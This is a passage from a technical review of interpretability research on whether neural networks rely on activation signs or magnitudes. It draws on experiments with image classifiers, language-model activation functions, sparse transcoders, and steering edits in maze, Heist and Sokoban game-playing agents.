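MemGLU changes the negative side as well as the positive tail. It is an odd function, so negative and positive pre-activations of equal size produce equally strong outputs. Negating both the gate's weights and the linear branch's weights therefore leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, just as two sign changes cancel in a tanh unit. The gate no longer has an open and a closed side, and its sign is arbitrary. Its negative outputs can also be stronger than SiLU's. In the 30-million-parameter models, a pre-activation of -1 gives about -0.35, compared with -0.27 for SiLU. The result therefore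 shows that a network can do without SwiGLU's positive tail when it gets a stronger negative side in exchange, but not whether it could do without the tail if the negative side stayed the same.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested the negative side by training models with 51 million parameters with and without the negative part of the gate function. With two runs of each, they could not distinguish the losses. The models without the negative part still shrank their input, but only 32% as much. Their closed gates output exactly zero, so the remaining shrinking must have come from other neurons. Networks of this size apparently replace part of what closed gates normally do and reach similar losses without the rest.

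Conversion falls between editing a finished model and training a new one. A researcher changes a trained model's activation function and then trains the model further. Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined two public conversions of Llama-2-7B to ReLU, ReluLLaMA-7B and ProSparse-7B. Both kept about a tenth of the original model's shrinking effect. Their MLPs slightly reinforced what the previous layer had written, instead of counteracting it as the original's did.

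They also converted a model themselves, which let them include a proper control. They continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of SiLU, and measured the cosine between the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream. This cosine is negative when the vectors partly cancel. It rose from -0.184 to +0.021, but was still -0.170 in a copy that received the same further training with SiLU unchanged. The change therefore came from removing the negative values, not from the extra training. Three runs agreed, as did a single run with Llama-3.2-1B.

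The conversion raised the loss by 0.165, which is an increase of about 18% in perplexity. Kong and colleagues doubled perplexity in far larger models by zeroing the negative gate values of just 2% of neurons, whereas the conversion removed the negative values of every neuron. Further training let the other weights compensate for most of the damage. Longer training might close the remaining gap, since the 51-million-parameter models trained without negative values from the start were not measurably worse. Alternatively, removing negative values may do harm only in larger models.

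## Keeping the sign and discarding the magnitude

Zeroing or reversing negative outputs damages a language model, but that doesn't show whether the sign alone is enough. A more direct test keeps the sign of every activation and replaces its magnitude with a number unrelated to the input. Göring and colleagues ran this test on image classifiers and concluded that classification depends far more on signs than on magnitudes.

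They write each post-activation as a product:

$$h_j(x)=S_j(x)\,M_j(x),\qquad S_j\in\{-1,+1\},\qquad M_j=|h_j|.$$

The sign $S_j$ is +1 if $h_j$ is positive and -1 otherwise. The signs of all the neurons together form the network's "sign code".

### Classifying images from signs alone

Their first experiment used only the signs of the activations in the last hidden layer. To classify a new image, they found the 15 training images whose signs differed from the new image's in the fewest positions, and assigned it the most common class among them. This nearest-neighbour classifier does not use magnitudes, activations from earlier layers or the network's output weights.

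They compared the sign classifier with 540 trained models, which were plain feedforward networks, ResNet-18s (convolutional networks with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output) and vision transformers. Each type used ReLU, GELU, SiLU or tanh and was trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (both small photographs). The sign classifier's accuracy closely followed the full model's. In a separate sweep over width and depth, the accuracy gap was large for narrow or shallow networks and fell below 3 percentage points once they were both wide and deep.

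The gap in accuracy is sometimes larger. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, a network with eight layers of 1,024 neurons scored 82.6% and its sign classifier scored about 78%. With ten layers, the scores were 83.0% and about 82.5%. Even when the two classifiers are equally accurate, they can make different mistakes.

Width alone would explain part of the match. If a layer's weights are random, the expected share of signs that differ between two inputs is $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the inputs. Inputs 30 degrees apart differ in about a sixth of their signs, and the observed share tends to be closer to the expected one in a wider layer. The signs of a wide layer can therefore identify an image's nearest neighbours by angle, even if training gave signs no special role. Trained weights aren't random, but the random case shows how much information the signs of a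 wide layer can carry.

The experiment doesn't show that magnitudes hold less information than signs. A ReLU unit's magnitude is zero exactly when its sign counts as -1, so the magnitudes in a ReLU layer determine the layer's whole sign code.

### Random flips and random magnitudes

Göring and colleagues then edited the networks in two ways. In the first, they flipped the sign of each neuron in every hidden layer with probability $\alpha$. Later layers computed their outputs from the changed values.

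In the second, they ran the network once without edits and stored every sign. They then ran it again, replacing the magnitude of each chosen neuron with $|\eta|$, where $\eta$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and forcing all the signs at every layer back to the stored ones.

The experiments tested both edits with all four activation functions, on feedforward networks for SVHN and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing, in all eight cases. Flipping 10% of the signs was enough for tanh feedforward networks and for ResNet-18. With every magnitude replaced, ResNet-18 still classified 93 to 95% of images correctly, while the feedforward networks lost between 2 and 36 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the activation function.

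| Function | Accuracy lost | Even part at an input of 1 | Random magnitudes larger than any negative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 36 points | 0.50 | 100% |
| GELU | about 34 points | 0.34 | 87% |
| SiLU | about 32 points | 0.23 | 78% |
| tanh | about 2 points | 0 | 32% |

Göring and colleagues attribute this ranking to the even part of each function, which the sign cannot convey. The order fits this explanation, but the amounts don't fit well. The even part falls by more than half from ReLU to SiLU, while the loss falls by only 4 points. The main contrast is between tanh and the other three functions.

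They also argue that the sign determines a tanh unit's output because tanh is odd. That doesn't follow, since $f(z)=z$ is also odd and its output can have any magnitude. Oddness does ensure that inputs of -3 and +3 give outputs of equal magnitude. In trained tanh networks, the average magnitude was almost the same for both signs, so drawing the magnitudes for both from one distribution did little harm.

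The last column of the table, calculated from each function's range, suggests a more concrete explanation. Most of the random magnitudes are larger than the magnitude of any negative output of GELU or SiLU, so the edit fills the layer with negative values that these functions can't produce.

The ReLU entry applies only if inactive units, whose sign counts as -1, also receive random magnitudes. If the edit leaves them at 0, it creates no values that ReLU can't produce, and ReLU's loss must have another cause. Drawing each magnitude from values the neuron normally produces with that sign would avoid the problem for all four functions.

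### What replacing every magnitude tests

Replacing every magnitude in every layer is a weaker test than it sounds. After full replacement, the last hidden layer of a feedforward network contains

$$\tilde h^{(L)}_j=S^{(L)}_j(x)\,|\eta_j|.$$

The signs come from the unedited run and the magnitudes from a random number generator, so nothing that the earlier layers compute in the edited run reaches the output. Replacing only the last hidden layer's magnitudes would have the same effect. Editing the earlier layers matters only when $\alpha$ is below 1, because the unedited neurons then compute their magnitudes from corrupted inputs.

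Full replacement therefore tests whether the output weights can recover the class from the last layer's signs, not whether the earlier layers could have produced those signs without accurate magnitudes. Göring and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they enforced the signs on purpose, because corrupted magnitudes would otherwise flip signs in later layers.

Since only the last layer counts, this result can be compared with another of their measurements, in which they replaced each magnitude in that layer with the neuron's average for that sign, the best constant for the purpose. In SiLU feedforward networks on SVHN with at least six layers and 64 neurons per layer, the prediction stayed the same on more than 90% of test images, so accuracy can't have dropped by more than 10 points. Random magnitudes lowered accuracy by 32 points. If the network in that experiment was similar in size,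 at least 22 of those points came from using random numbers in place of each neuron's usual magnitudes. This supports the case for signs, because it suggests that the variation in magnitude from image to image matters little for accuracy.

ResNet-18 is harder to interpret because of its skip connections. Each of its eight blocks computes a change, multiplies it by $1/\sqrt8$, or about 0.35, and adds it to the block's input. Göring and colleagues define signs both inside the blocks and at their outputs. If the edit covers the outputs, the formula above applies to the last block, and the earlier blocks again have no influence. If the edit covers only the inside of each block, the skip connections carry unedited magnitudes around the edit. Göring and colleagues credit the high accuracy to skip connections that preserve the signs, but wherever the edit enforces the signs, those signs are correct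 with or without a skip connection.

Pooling could also explain the result. After its last block, ResNet-18 averages each channel over a map of 4 by 4 positions. The random magnitudes have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so averaging 16 of them cuts the noise from 76% of the mean to 19%. The average also depends on how many positions are positive, so a channel that is positive at 12 positions gets a higher average than one that is positive at 4. This gives the channel as a whole a graded strength again. A stricter test would multiply the whole map by one random number per channel and image, so that averaging couldn't remove the noise.

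### Comparing the two edits at one layer

Flipping 20% of the signs could do more damage simply because it disturbs each layer more. One way to check is to measure the cosine between the original and edited activations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

If a random fraction $\alpha$ of the signs flips, the expected cosine is $1-2\alpha$, which is 0.6 for 20%. For random magnitudes with the signs kept, it is approximately

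$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|h|\;\mathbb{E}|\eta|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h^2]\;\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]}}.$$

If the original magnitudes are also distributed like absolute values of normal draws, the cosine equals $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. The two changes also move the activations by similar distances, 0.89 times their original length for flipping and 0.85 times for replacing the magnitudes, if the old and new magnitudes have the same scale. In a ReLU layer with half its units inactive, the cosine stays at 0.64 if those units remain at 0 but falls to 0.45 if they receive random negative values.

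Within one layer, replacing every magnitude disturbs the activations about as much as flipping a fifth of the signs, so the size of the magnitude edit alone doesn't explain why it looks harmless. But the cosine doesn't measure what happens in later layers, where the two experiments differ most.

In a wide network with random weights whose units output only their signs, flipping 20% of the signs in the first layer reduces the cosine similarity between the original and altered outputs to 0.6. About 30% of the signs in the second layer then change. The experimenter flips a random 20% of the signs there too, which brings the share of wrong signs to 38%, since some flips restore the original sign. By the same calculation, 45% are wrong in the third layer and 48% in the fourth. At 50%, no information would be left. In the magnitude experiment, no signs are wrong in any layer, because the stored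 signs replace the computed ones.

If the signs were not enforced, replacing the magnitudes in one layer of a random network with random ones would change about 28% of the signs in the next layer, almost as many as the sign flips do. Trained networks may resist one disturbance better than the other, but testing this would require letting both spread to later layers.

One could also confine both edits to the last hidden layer. The output weights are linear, so flipping a random 20% of the signs there multiplies each class's score by 0.6 on average, apart from constant terms. That scaling alone wouldn't change which class scores highest, and in a wide layer the random errors would mostly average out, so flipping signs in this layer alone might do little damage. Göring and colleagues flipped signs in every hidden layer, so the collapse they found at 20% is evidence about errors that build up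 through a network. It can't be compared directly with the effect of a magnitude edit made only in the last hidden layer.

### Swapping signs between images

Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, edited one layer at a time and let the later layers run freely. The experiment takes two images of different classes, A and B, and gives the network the magnitudes of A with the signs of B:

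$$\tilde h=|h_A|\,\mathrm{sign}(h_B).$$

It then records which image's class the network predicts. The test uses 2,488 image pairs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, predictions followed the signs from the first block onwards, and did so in 91% of cases by the last block. In ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, swapping signs before the ReLU at the end of a late block had the same effect in up to 88% of cases. Swapping them in the early blocks almost never did, so signs from an early layer don't preserve the class through the rest of the network when the magnitudes come from another image. Göring and colleagues ruled out failures of this kind by enforcing the signs at every layer.

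The successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the mixture is much closer to B than to A. Yıldırım proves that its cosine with $h_B$ equals the cosine between the two lists of magnitudes, which was about 0.7 to 0.8. Its cosine with $h_A$ is near zero if the two images' signs agree about half the time. Yıldırım notes that the algebra raises the first cosine and bases the argument on the predictions instead. But a linear readout, which gives signs no special role, would also usually choose B for a mixture this close to it.

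Replacing each magnitude with its average over a batch of images left ViT-B/16 above 90% accuracy but took ResNet-50 close to chance. This seems to contradict the 93 to 95% that ResNet-18 kept with random magnitudes. The results probably differ because the two experiments treat zero differently. Yıldırım describes every sign after a ReLU as positive, so an inactive unit also receives the average magnitude. All images then produce the same activations, and no network could tell them apart. Göring and colleagues count inactive units as negative, which keeps them distinct from active ones.

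### The argument from width

Göring and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why wide networks should depend mostly on signs. Let $\mu_j(s)$ be the average magnitude of neuron $j$ when its sign is $s$. The score for class $c$ then splits exactly into a part that depends only on signs and a remainder:

$$f_c=\underbrace{\sum_j w_{cj}S_j\,\mu_j(S_j)+b_c}_{\text{signs only}}+\underbrace{\sum_j w_{cj}S_j\,[M_j-\mu_j(S_j)]}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

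Suppose each of the $d$ neurons in the last hidden layer, on average, slightly raises the winning class's score relative to the other classes. That class's lead in the sign-only part then grows in proportion to $d$. If the deviations in magnitude are nearly independent, they partly cancel, and the remainder grows only as $\sqrt d$. The ratio of the lead to the typical remainder, $Z$, should therefore grow as $\sqrt d$.

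They prove that the sign-only prediction differs from the network's on at most a fraction $(C-1)\,\mathbb{E}[Z^{-2}]$ of inputs, where $C$ is the number of classes and $Z$ uses the closest competing class. With ten classes and $Z=10$ on every input, the bound is 9%. At $Z=3$ it is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

In practice, the ratio grew more slowly than $\sqrt d$. In 12-layer SiLU networks trained on CIFAR-10, the median was about 6 at a width of 64, 9 at 256, and 10 at both 1,024 and 4,096. If nothing else changed, increasing the width from 64 to 4,096 should multiply $Z$ by 8, but $Z$ less than doubled. This may be because neurons in wide layers do not deviate independently. On SVHN, the average correlation between their deviations was at most 0.10 up to a width of 256, but reached about 0.6 in some wider networks.

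Depth matters as well. With a single hidden layer, $Z$ stayed below 0.23 even at a width of 4,096, because the neurons' signs hardly favoured the right class.

For tanh networks the median was about 0.5, far too low for the bound to be informative, even though tanh feedforward networks lost the least accuracy when random numbers replaced their magnitudes. Both results can hold because a large remainder can favour the same class as the signs, but the theory then doesn't explain the case in which signs alone work best.

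### Changing the training instead

In the last of their experiments, Göring and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed images of the same class towards different patterns of active neurons. An eight-layer SiLU network trained on SVHN with this penalty still learned at least 97% of its training images, but its test accuracy fell to about 40%. Similar networks trained without the penalty scored over 80%.

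They take this as evidence that networks need similar signs within a class to classify new images. But the penalty also changes magnitudes. SiLU units produce large outputs only when they are active, so two images that share no active neurons also have very different magnitudes. The experiment shows that images of the same class need to share something inside the network, but it can't separate the effect of signs from that of magnitudes.

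Older work trained classifiers that discard the sign and keep the magnitude. *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (Guth, Zarka and Mallat, 2021) built networks from filters that respond to stripes of a given direction and spacing. Each response is a complex number, which has a magnitude and an angle called its phase. Phase generalizes sign, since positive real numbers have a phase of 0 degrees and negative ones have a phase of 180 degrees. The networks keep the magnitude of each response and drop the phase, which is the complex version of taking an absolute value.

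Discarding the phase helps because phase depends on position. If a striped pattern moves by half a stripe period, a real filter's response can change from +3 to -3 although the object is the same. The responses cancel when averaged over positions, so a linear classifier can't use them, but their absolute values are both 3.

Guth and colleagues fixed the filters in advance and trained only the final linear classifier and the weights that mix channels between layers. One version passed on both the original responses and their magnitudes. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified. The ResNet is ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet.

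| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitudes only, no trained mixing | 27.7 | 73.0 |
| Magnitudes only, trained mixing | 11.7 | 35.9 |
| Magnitudes and original responses, trained mixing | 7.7 | 30.1 |
| ResNet | 8.8 | 30.2 |

Guth and colleagues then tested the reverse, with functions that keep the phase and shrink the magnitude. On CIFAR-10, the error rose to between 36.7 and 40.7% without the original responses and to between 17.0 and 22.5% with them. They conclude that removing phase is necessary and sufficient for high accuracy. "Sufficient" is a little strong, since the version that matched ResNet also received the phases, and magnitudes alone fell 2.9 points short on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet.

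"Necessary" also needs a qualification. Tanh keeps the sign and shrinks the magnitude too, yet Göring and colleagues' tanh networks reached about the same accuracy as the others, probably because ordinary tanh layers add a constant before applying the function. In a stack of odd functions without constants, negating the input always negates the output, so the stack can't compute a function like $|c|$. Adding constants makes such functions possible. For example, $\tanh(c-1)-\tanh(c+1)$ has the same value at -3 and +3.

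The two studies concern different signs, so one can find that signs carry the class while the other finds that discarding signs is what makes classification work. Guth and colleagues show that a sum of ReLU units can compute the magnitude of a filter's response. For a response $c$, two opposed ReLU units sum to $|c|$. Each unit is active for only one sign of $c$, but their sum is the same for either sign. An ordinary network can therefore depend on which units are active without depending on the phase of the pattern they detect together.

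The magnitude-only network is also a counterexample to any general rule that accurate classifiers rely on signs. The outputs of its magnitude layers are never negative, so their signs carry almost no information, and randomising their magnitudes would erase the information about the image. The sign-code result applies to networks trained with particular activation functions and doesn't follow from the task of recognising images.

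### Features that are either on or off

Sparse autoencoders allow a similar test in language models. Their features normally have a strength of zero or more, so keeping only whether a feature is active is like keeping the sign of a ReLU unit. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained versions in which each feature is either 0 or 1. An active feature then always adds the same amount of its direction to the output, whereas in a standard autoencoder it could add 0.5 or 4 times that direction.

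They hoped to make features easier to interpret. Many features have a clear meaning when strongly active but respond to unrelated text when weakly active, and a feature with only one strength cannot be weakly active. Most of their tests used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The language models were SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B.

Replacing the model's own MLP output with the binary transcoder's output raised the prediction loss more than replacing it with the continuous transcoder's. Activation strengths therefore carried useful information that the binary features did not recover, even though the binary transcoder was trained under that restriction.

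To measure interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 write an explanation of each feature and then use it to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.880 for binary features and 0.779 for continuous ones. Weighted by how often each feature was active, the averages were 0.801 and 0.658. This comparison comes from a single training run. In three runs on the smaller model, binary features also scored as well or better in the unweighted average but often scored worse in the weighted one.

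The reason was a group of binary features that were active extremely often. In one layer of the smaller model, the most frequent was active on over half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information usually stored in weak activations had moved into these features. They call the result mainly negative and advise against binary features for most purposes, though they suggest combining binary and continuous features.

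Binary features did better at the narrower task of detecting a concept. A small classifier that used only a few features was more accurate with binary features in three of the four layers tested. In layer 9, for example, its accuracy was 66.9% with binary features and 60.3% without them. Concept detection is more like image classification than text prediction is, because it also requires choosing among only a few answers.

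An important difference between these results and the sign code is how the outcome is measured. An image classifier's accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score. If the correct class leads by 1 instead of 5, accuracy stays the same, but the class's probability can change greatly, and prediction loss depends on that probability. Göring and colleagues report accuracy and agreement between predictions, so random magnitudes could have distorted their networks' probabilities without affecting the reported results.

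### Tasks that need magnitudes

The sign-code experiments cover image classification on MNIST, SVHN and the two CIFAR sets, all small by current standards. Göring and colleagues leave larger models, language and regression (predicting a quantity instead of a class) to future work. Yıldırım's tests use larger photographs and networks, but still only for classification.

A pure sign code is most likely to fail at regression. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms doubles every activation and the output but changes no signs. Such a network must use magnitudes to estimate brightness, because its signs are identical for a dim image and a brighter copy of it. A classifier's prediction doesn't depend on this overall scale, since doubling every class's score leaves the same class with the highest score.

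Language models fall between the two, since they choose among tokens but must also give each one a probability. Kong and colleagues' work on negative pre-activations also suggests that some neurons distinguish tokens by differences in magnitude among values of the same sign. To test how much a language model depends on such differences, one could replace each magnitude with the neuron's average for that sign, one layer at a time, and let the later layers compute their activations from the changed values.

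## Signed spatial channels in game-playing networks

Networks that play board-based games allow a more detailed test of an edit than accuracy or loss, which reduce its effect to a single number. In a convolutional network of this kind, each channel is a map of the board, so a researcher can edit only one part of that map and watch where the agent goes.

The map also makes controls easy. Convolutional layers use the same weights at every position, so an experimenter can make the same edit in two different corridors. If the agent avoids whichever corridor contains the edit, the size of the edit can't explain its choice. The control isn't perfect, because the three networks discussed here end in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position.

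Maps don't always line up with the board. The maze network below has 16 by 16 maps for a maze of 25 by 25 squares, so one activation doesn't correspond to exactly one square. In the Sokoban network, many maps are shifted a square or two from the true layout, in a direction that varies by channel. Researchers estimated the shift for each of 96 channels. Without a correction for the shift, an edit meant for a wall would change the floor next to it.

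### Cheese channels in a maze

An early example is the 2023 study *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues. Its maze-solving agent had learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner region of the maze during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Mini and colleagues looked at the activation maps and found eleven channels whose positive values follow the cheese. Channel 55, for example, is around 0.6 at the cheese and usually about -0.2 elsewhere. When they set a single activation in this channel to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, the agent often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese.

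To measure how well this worked, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct route to a target square. Over all the squares of 13 by 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a smaller edit to all eleven channels. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move about 1% of the time, though it could recover from mistakes. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to reach.

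A second test replaced all eleven channels with their values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. These channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese.

The post version of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* also examines the negative values in channel 55. One edit set the whole channel to -0.2, except for +5.6 at the target, and redirected the agent about as well as changing the single activation. The edit keeps the sign and typical size of the negative values but removes the differences among them, so those differences hardly matter for redirecting the agent. The post suggests that the differences may be "random garbage". The test with other mazes supports this, because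 it replaces the pattern of negative values and rarely changes the agent's move if the cheese is in the same place.

But both edits leave most of the map near -0.2, so they don't test whether the later layers depend on these values being negative. Multiplying the channel by -1 would raise the background to about +0.2, and zeroing the negative values would raise it to 0. The post mentions flipping and zeroing as interesting edits, but neither the post nor the paper gives results for them.

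The network's structure suggests that the flip would have the larger effect. The next block begins with a ReLU, which already turns -0.2 into 0, so zeroing the negatives can only affect the copy of the values that bypasses the block and reaches a later convolutional layer. A flip would also affect the block itself, because the ReLU would let +0.2 through and remove the -0.6 that now marks the cheese. The flip could therefore do more damage even if the later layers made no use of the negative values.

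Zeroing the background is also a fairly large edit, even though each activation changes little. Moving 256 activations by 0.2 each shifts the map by a Euclidean distance of $0.2\times\sqrt{256}=3.2$, compared with 5.7 for raising one activation from -0.2 to 5.5. A change in behaviour after zeroing could come from this shift in the map's overall level, even if negative values have no special meaning.

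Mini and colleagues compared the effects of adding and subtracting a steering vector. They recorded the whole layer's activations with and without the cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at a fork from 0.81 to 0.03, but adding it had almost no effect. When they used a similar vector for the top right corner, adding it strengthened the network's attraction to that corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction.

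One explanation for the first result is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the later layers. In several mazes, subtracting it made the agent behave almost exactly as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector gives the later layers more evidence of cheese they have already detected. The odd and even parts of the effect are about equally large and cancel when the vector is added.

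Later layers can also use the overall level of a map. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) proposes that, in one maze network, a high total in channel 121 makes the agent go up. In mazes where the cheese usually lay in another direction, the agent still went up in 96% of cases. The paper then compares the agent with a version in which channel 121 was zero everywhere.

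### Shared channels in Heist

The overall level also matters in Heist, where the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in turn, opens a lock with each and then takes a gem. The Heist thesis replayed the same walk through a T-shaped maze with each of the three keys and the gem at the end. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different average levels, although the cheese channels might lead one to expect a separate set for each object.

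During the walk, the averages for the four objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the next layer, conv4a. Sparse autoencoders trained on these layers did not separate the objects either, which makes it less likely that the objects share channels because several specialised features are packed into them.

The thesis describes this as encoding the target in the activation's magnitude, but the measurements are averages of signed values. Over the course of one game, the average of channel 18 in conv4a rose from -12.6 to -0.8, so its value increased while its magnitude fell. Recording this change alone doesn't show whether the later layers respond to the value or to the magnitude.

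The experimenters then added the same offset to every activation in every channel of a layer. They used a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any object. The table shows some of the results.

| Layer | Offset | Object collected |
|---|---|---|
| conv4a | 0 | blue key, 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | green key, 94% |
| conv4a | -5.8 | red key, 52% |
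| conv2a | +0.30 | red key, 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | gem, 12.2% |

The agent could still navigate the maze after most of these edits, although it more often collected nothing when the offsets were extreme. It was hard to steer the agent to the gem by editing the later layers, but an offset in the first layer, conv1a, sent it there up to 50% of the time.

The thesis proposes that a positive offset imitates a later stage of the game, when the activations are less negative and the blue key is gone. Channel 18 fits this idea in one respect. Its average rose by 11.8 over the game, which is 3.9 per key if each of the three keys contributed equally. An offset of 4.8 would then correspond to a game with just over one key collected, when the green key comes next.

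By the same reasoning, an offset of around +8 should select the red key. But in conv4a, the agent went for the red key most often when the offset was negative. The thesis suggests that the signal may wrap around, but does not explain this result. In conv2a, the red key peaked at a lower positive offset than the gem, as the explanation predicts.

An offset can have opposite effects on different units in the next layer. If no nonlinear function comes in between, a unit with weights $w_k$ receives

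$$\sum_k w_k(c_k+b)=\sum_k w_kc_k+b\sum_k w_k,$$

so the offset has the same effect as changing the unit's constant by $b$ times the sum of its weights. (Near the edges of the map, the sum covers fewer weights.) With an offset of 4.8, a unit whose weights sum to 0.5 gets an extra 2.4, and a unit whose weights sum to -0.5 loses 2.4. A positive offset in one layer therefore needn't act like a positive offset in another. The agent's switch to a new target might also come from shifted thresholds in the next layer, not from the mechanism that normally selects the target.

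The offset also doesn't show that the sign matters. Adding 4.8 to channel 18 at the start of that game would raise its average from -12.6 to -7.8, which is still negative. Individual activations between -4.8 and 0 would become positive, but the differences between activations would stay the same. Testing the sign would require checking whether the agent changes its target just when the activations cross zero.

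### Clamping one arm of the maze

Channel 18's average rises because its map has strongly negative regions that follow the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object suddenly move close to zero.

The experimenters clamped the activations to zero in three arms of a cross-shaped maze. The agent went to the fourth arm in every trial, although nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the clamped arms, regardless of which objects were there.

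Clamping negative regions to zero also raises the map's average, as a positive offset does. If the higher average explained the result, the agent should have switched to a particular object, wherever it was, but it avoided a particular place. Editing only part of the map makes it possible to distinguish these two effects.

Next, the experimenters removed channels from the edit one at a time to find out how many were necessary. Clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to keep the agent away from the chosen region in every trial. Leaving out one of the 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%. The signal therefore depends on several channels together, so flipping only one might have little effect.

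Another experiment in the thesis clamped one position in one channel to a range of values. Different ranges drew the agent to different objects. Most of the successful values were well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the thesis treats this result as evidence about the learned weights rather than about normal behaviour. It treats clamping to zero as more trustworthy because zero is a normal value. However, a whole arm of exact zeros in 13 channels may still be unusual, even though each zero is normal by itself.

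### What a negative region could mean

The thesis describes the negative values in one passage as suppressing future goals until the agent has completed the earlier ones, and in another as marking places worth visiting. Setting these values to zero should make the agent more likely to go to the corresponding locations if the first description is right, and less likely if the second is.

The agent avoided the clamped regions, which favours the second description. The timing also favours it, because the region around an object stays strongly negative until the agent collects the object. If the negative values were suppressing the object, they should move towards zero before the agent sets off, so that the object can become the current target.

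Clamping leaves open a third possibility, that the later layers use the size of the activation and ignore its sign. In that case, +8 would mark a place just as well as -8, and setting either to zero would remove the mark.

It may also be that the negative values have no effect. The clamp set both positive and negative activations to zero. If a ReLU comes directly after the edited layer, it turns -8 into 0 with or without the clamp, so the clamp's effect must come from positive activations in the same region. Zeroing only the negative values would test this. If the agent's behaviour didn't change, the negative regions would show what remains to be done without influencing where the agent goes.

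The thesis summary does not report flipping signs or editing only negative values, so the table below contains predictions. The predictions assume that every activation in one arm is -8 in the relevant channels, that the edit changes only this arm, and that the later layers respond smoothly on both sides of zero.

| Edit | -8 becomes | Negative values suppress a goal | Negative values mark a place to visit | Only the size marks a place |
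|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing negatives | 0 | more attractive | less attractive | less attractive |
| Sign flip | 8 | more attractive | less attractive | unchanged |
| Absolute value | 8 | more attractive | less attractive | unchanged |
| Tripling | -24 | less attractive | more attractive | more attractive |

Flipping the sign of the activations can distinguish the last two columns, but clamping can't. Tripling the activations serves as a control because it moves them as far as flipping does, in the opposite direction. If the agent avoided the arm after a flip and preferred it after tripling, the size of the disturbance could not explain the difference. Smaller steps in both directions would keep the values closer to their normal range.

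The unedited agent nearly always goes for the blue key, so an edit can't make it choose the blue arm much more often or the other arms much less often. Tests for avoidance should therefore use the blue arm, and tests for attraction should use another arm.

The flip and the absolute-value edit differ only if the arm also contains positive activations. If positive values make the later layers steer away from a place, flipping them could make those layers steer toward a wall or a dead end. The absolute-value edit would leave those values unchanged.

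Editing the whole map would also test these ideas. If negative values mark places to visit, zeroing all of them should leave the agent without a destination, so it might wander or stop. Flipping the sign of every value should instead make it avoid unfinished regions and prefer those it has already cleared. If negative values suppress goals, zeroing them should make every goal available, and the agent might take the nearest. If only magnitude matters, flipping every sign should change nothing.

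Setting every negative activation to the same value, such as their average, keeps the shape of the negative regions but removes any differences in how negative they are. If the agent still takes the blue key first, it must get the order from something other than those differences. If it still reaches the objects but no longer prefers the blue key, it probably uses the shape to decide where to go and the differences to help choose between places. Both inferences hold whether negative values suppress goals or mark them.

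### Plans and dead ends in Sokoban

An experiment of this kind exists for Sokoban, a game where the player can push boxes onto targets but not pull them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at ICLR 2026, studies a recurrent network that keeps a set of maps from one move to the next. The network has three convolutional layers with 32 channels each, and runs them all three times before every move.

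Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues inspected the 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which hold planned moves. In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high value on a square means the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold moves up to about fifty steps ahead.

To test this classification, Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values of a group of channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current picture of the board. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. It fell by 41.3% for a random set of 37 path channels, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

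Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels on 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time for the box-movement channels and 53.2% for the agent-movement channels. The second rate is lower partly because the agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Earlier edits based on probes had worked 82.5% and 20.7% of the time, respectively. They say the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan without affecting it.

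The network builds a plan by copying a move from one square to the next, starting from both the boxes and the targets. When the path reaches an obstacle, the channel takes a negative value there. The same weights then copy this negative value back along the path, which weakens the planned moves and allows another route to form.

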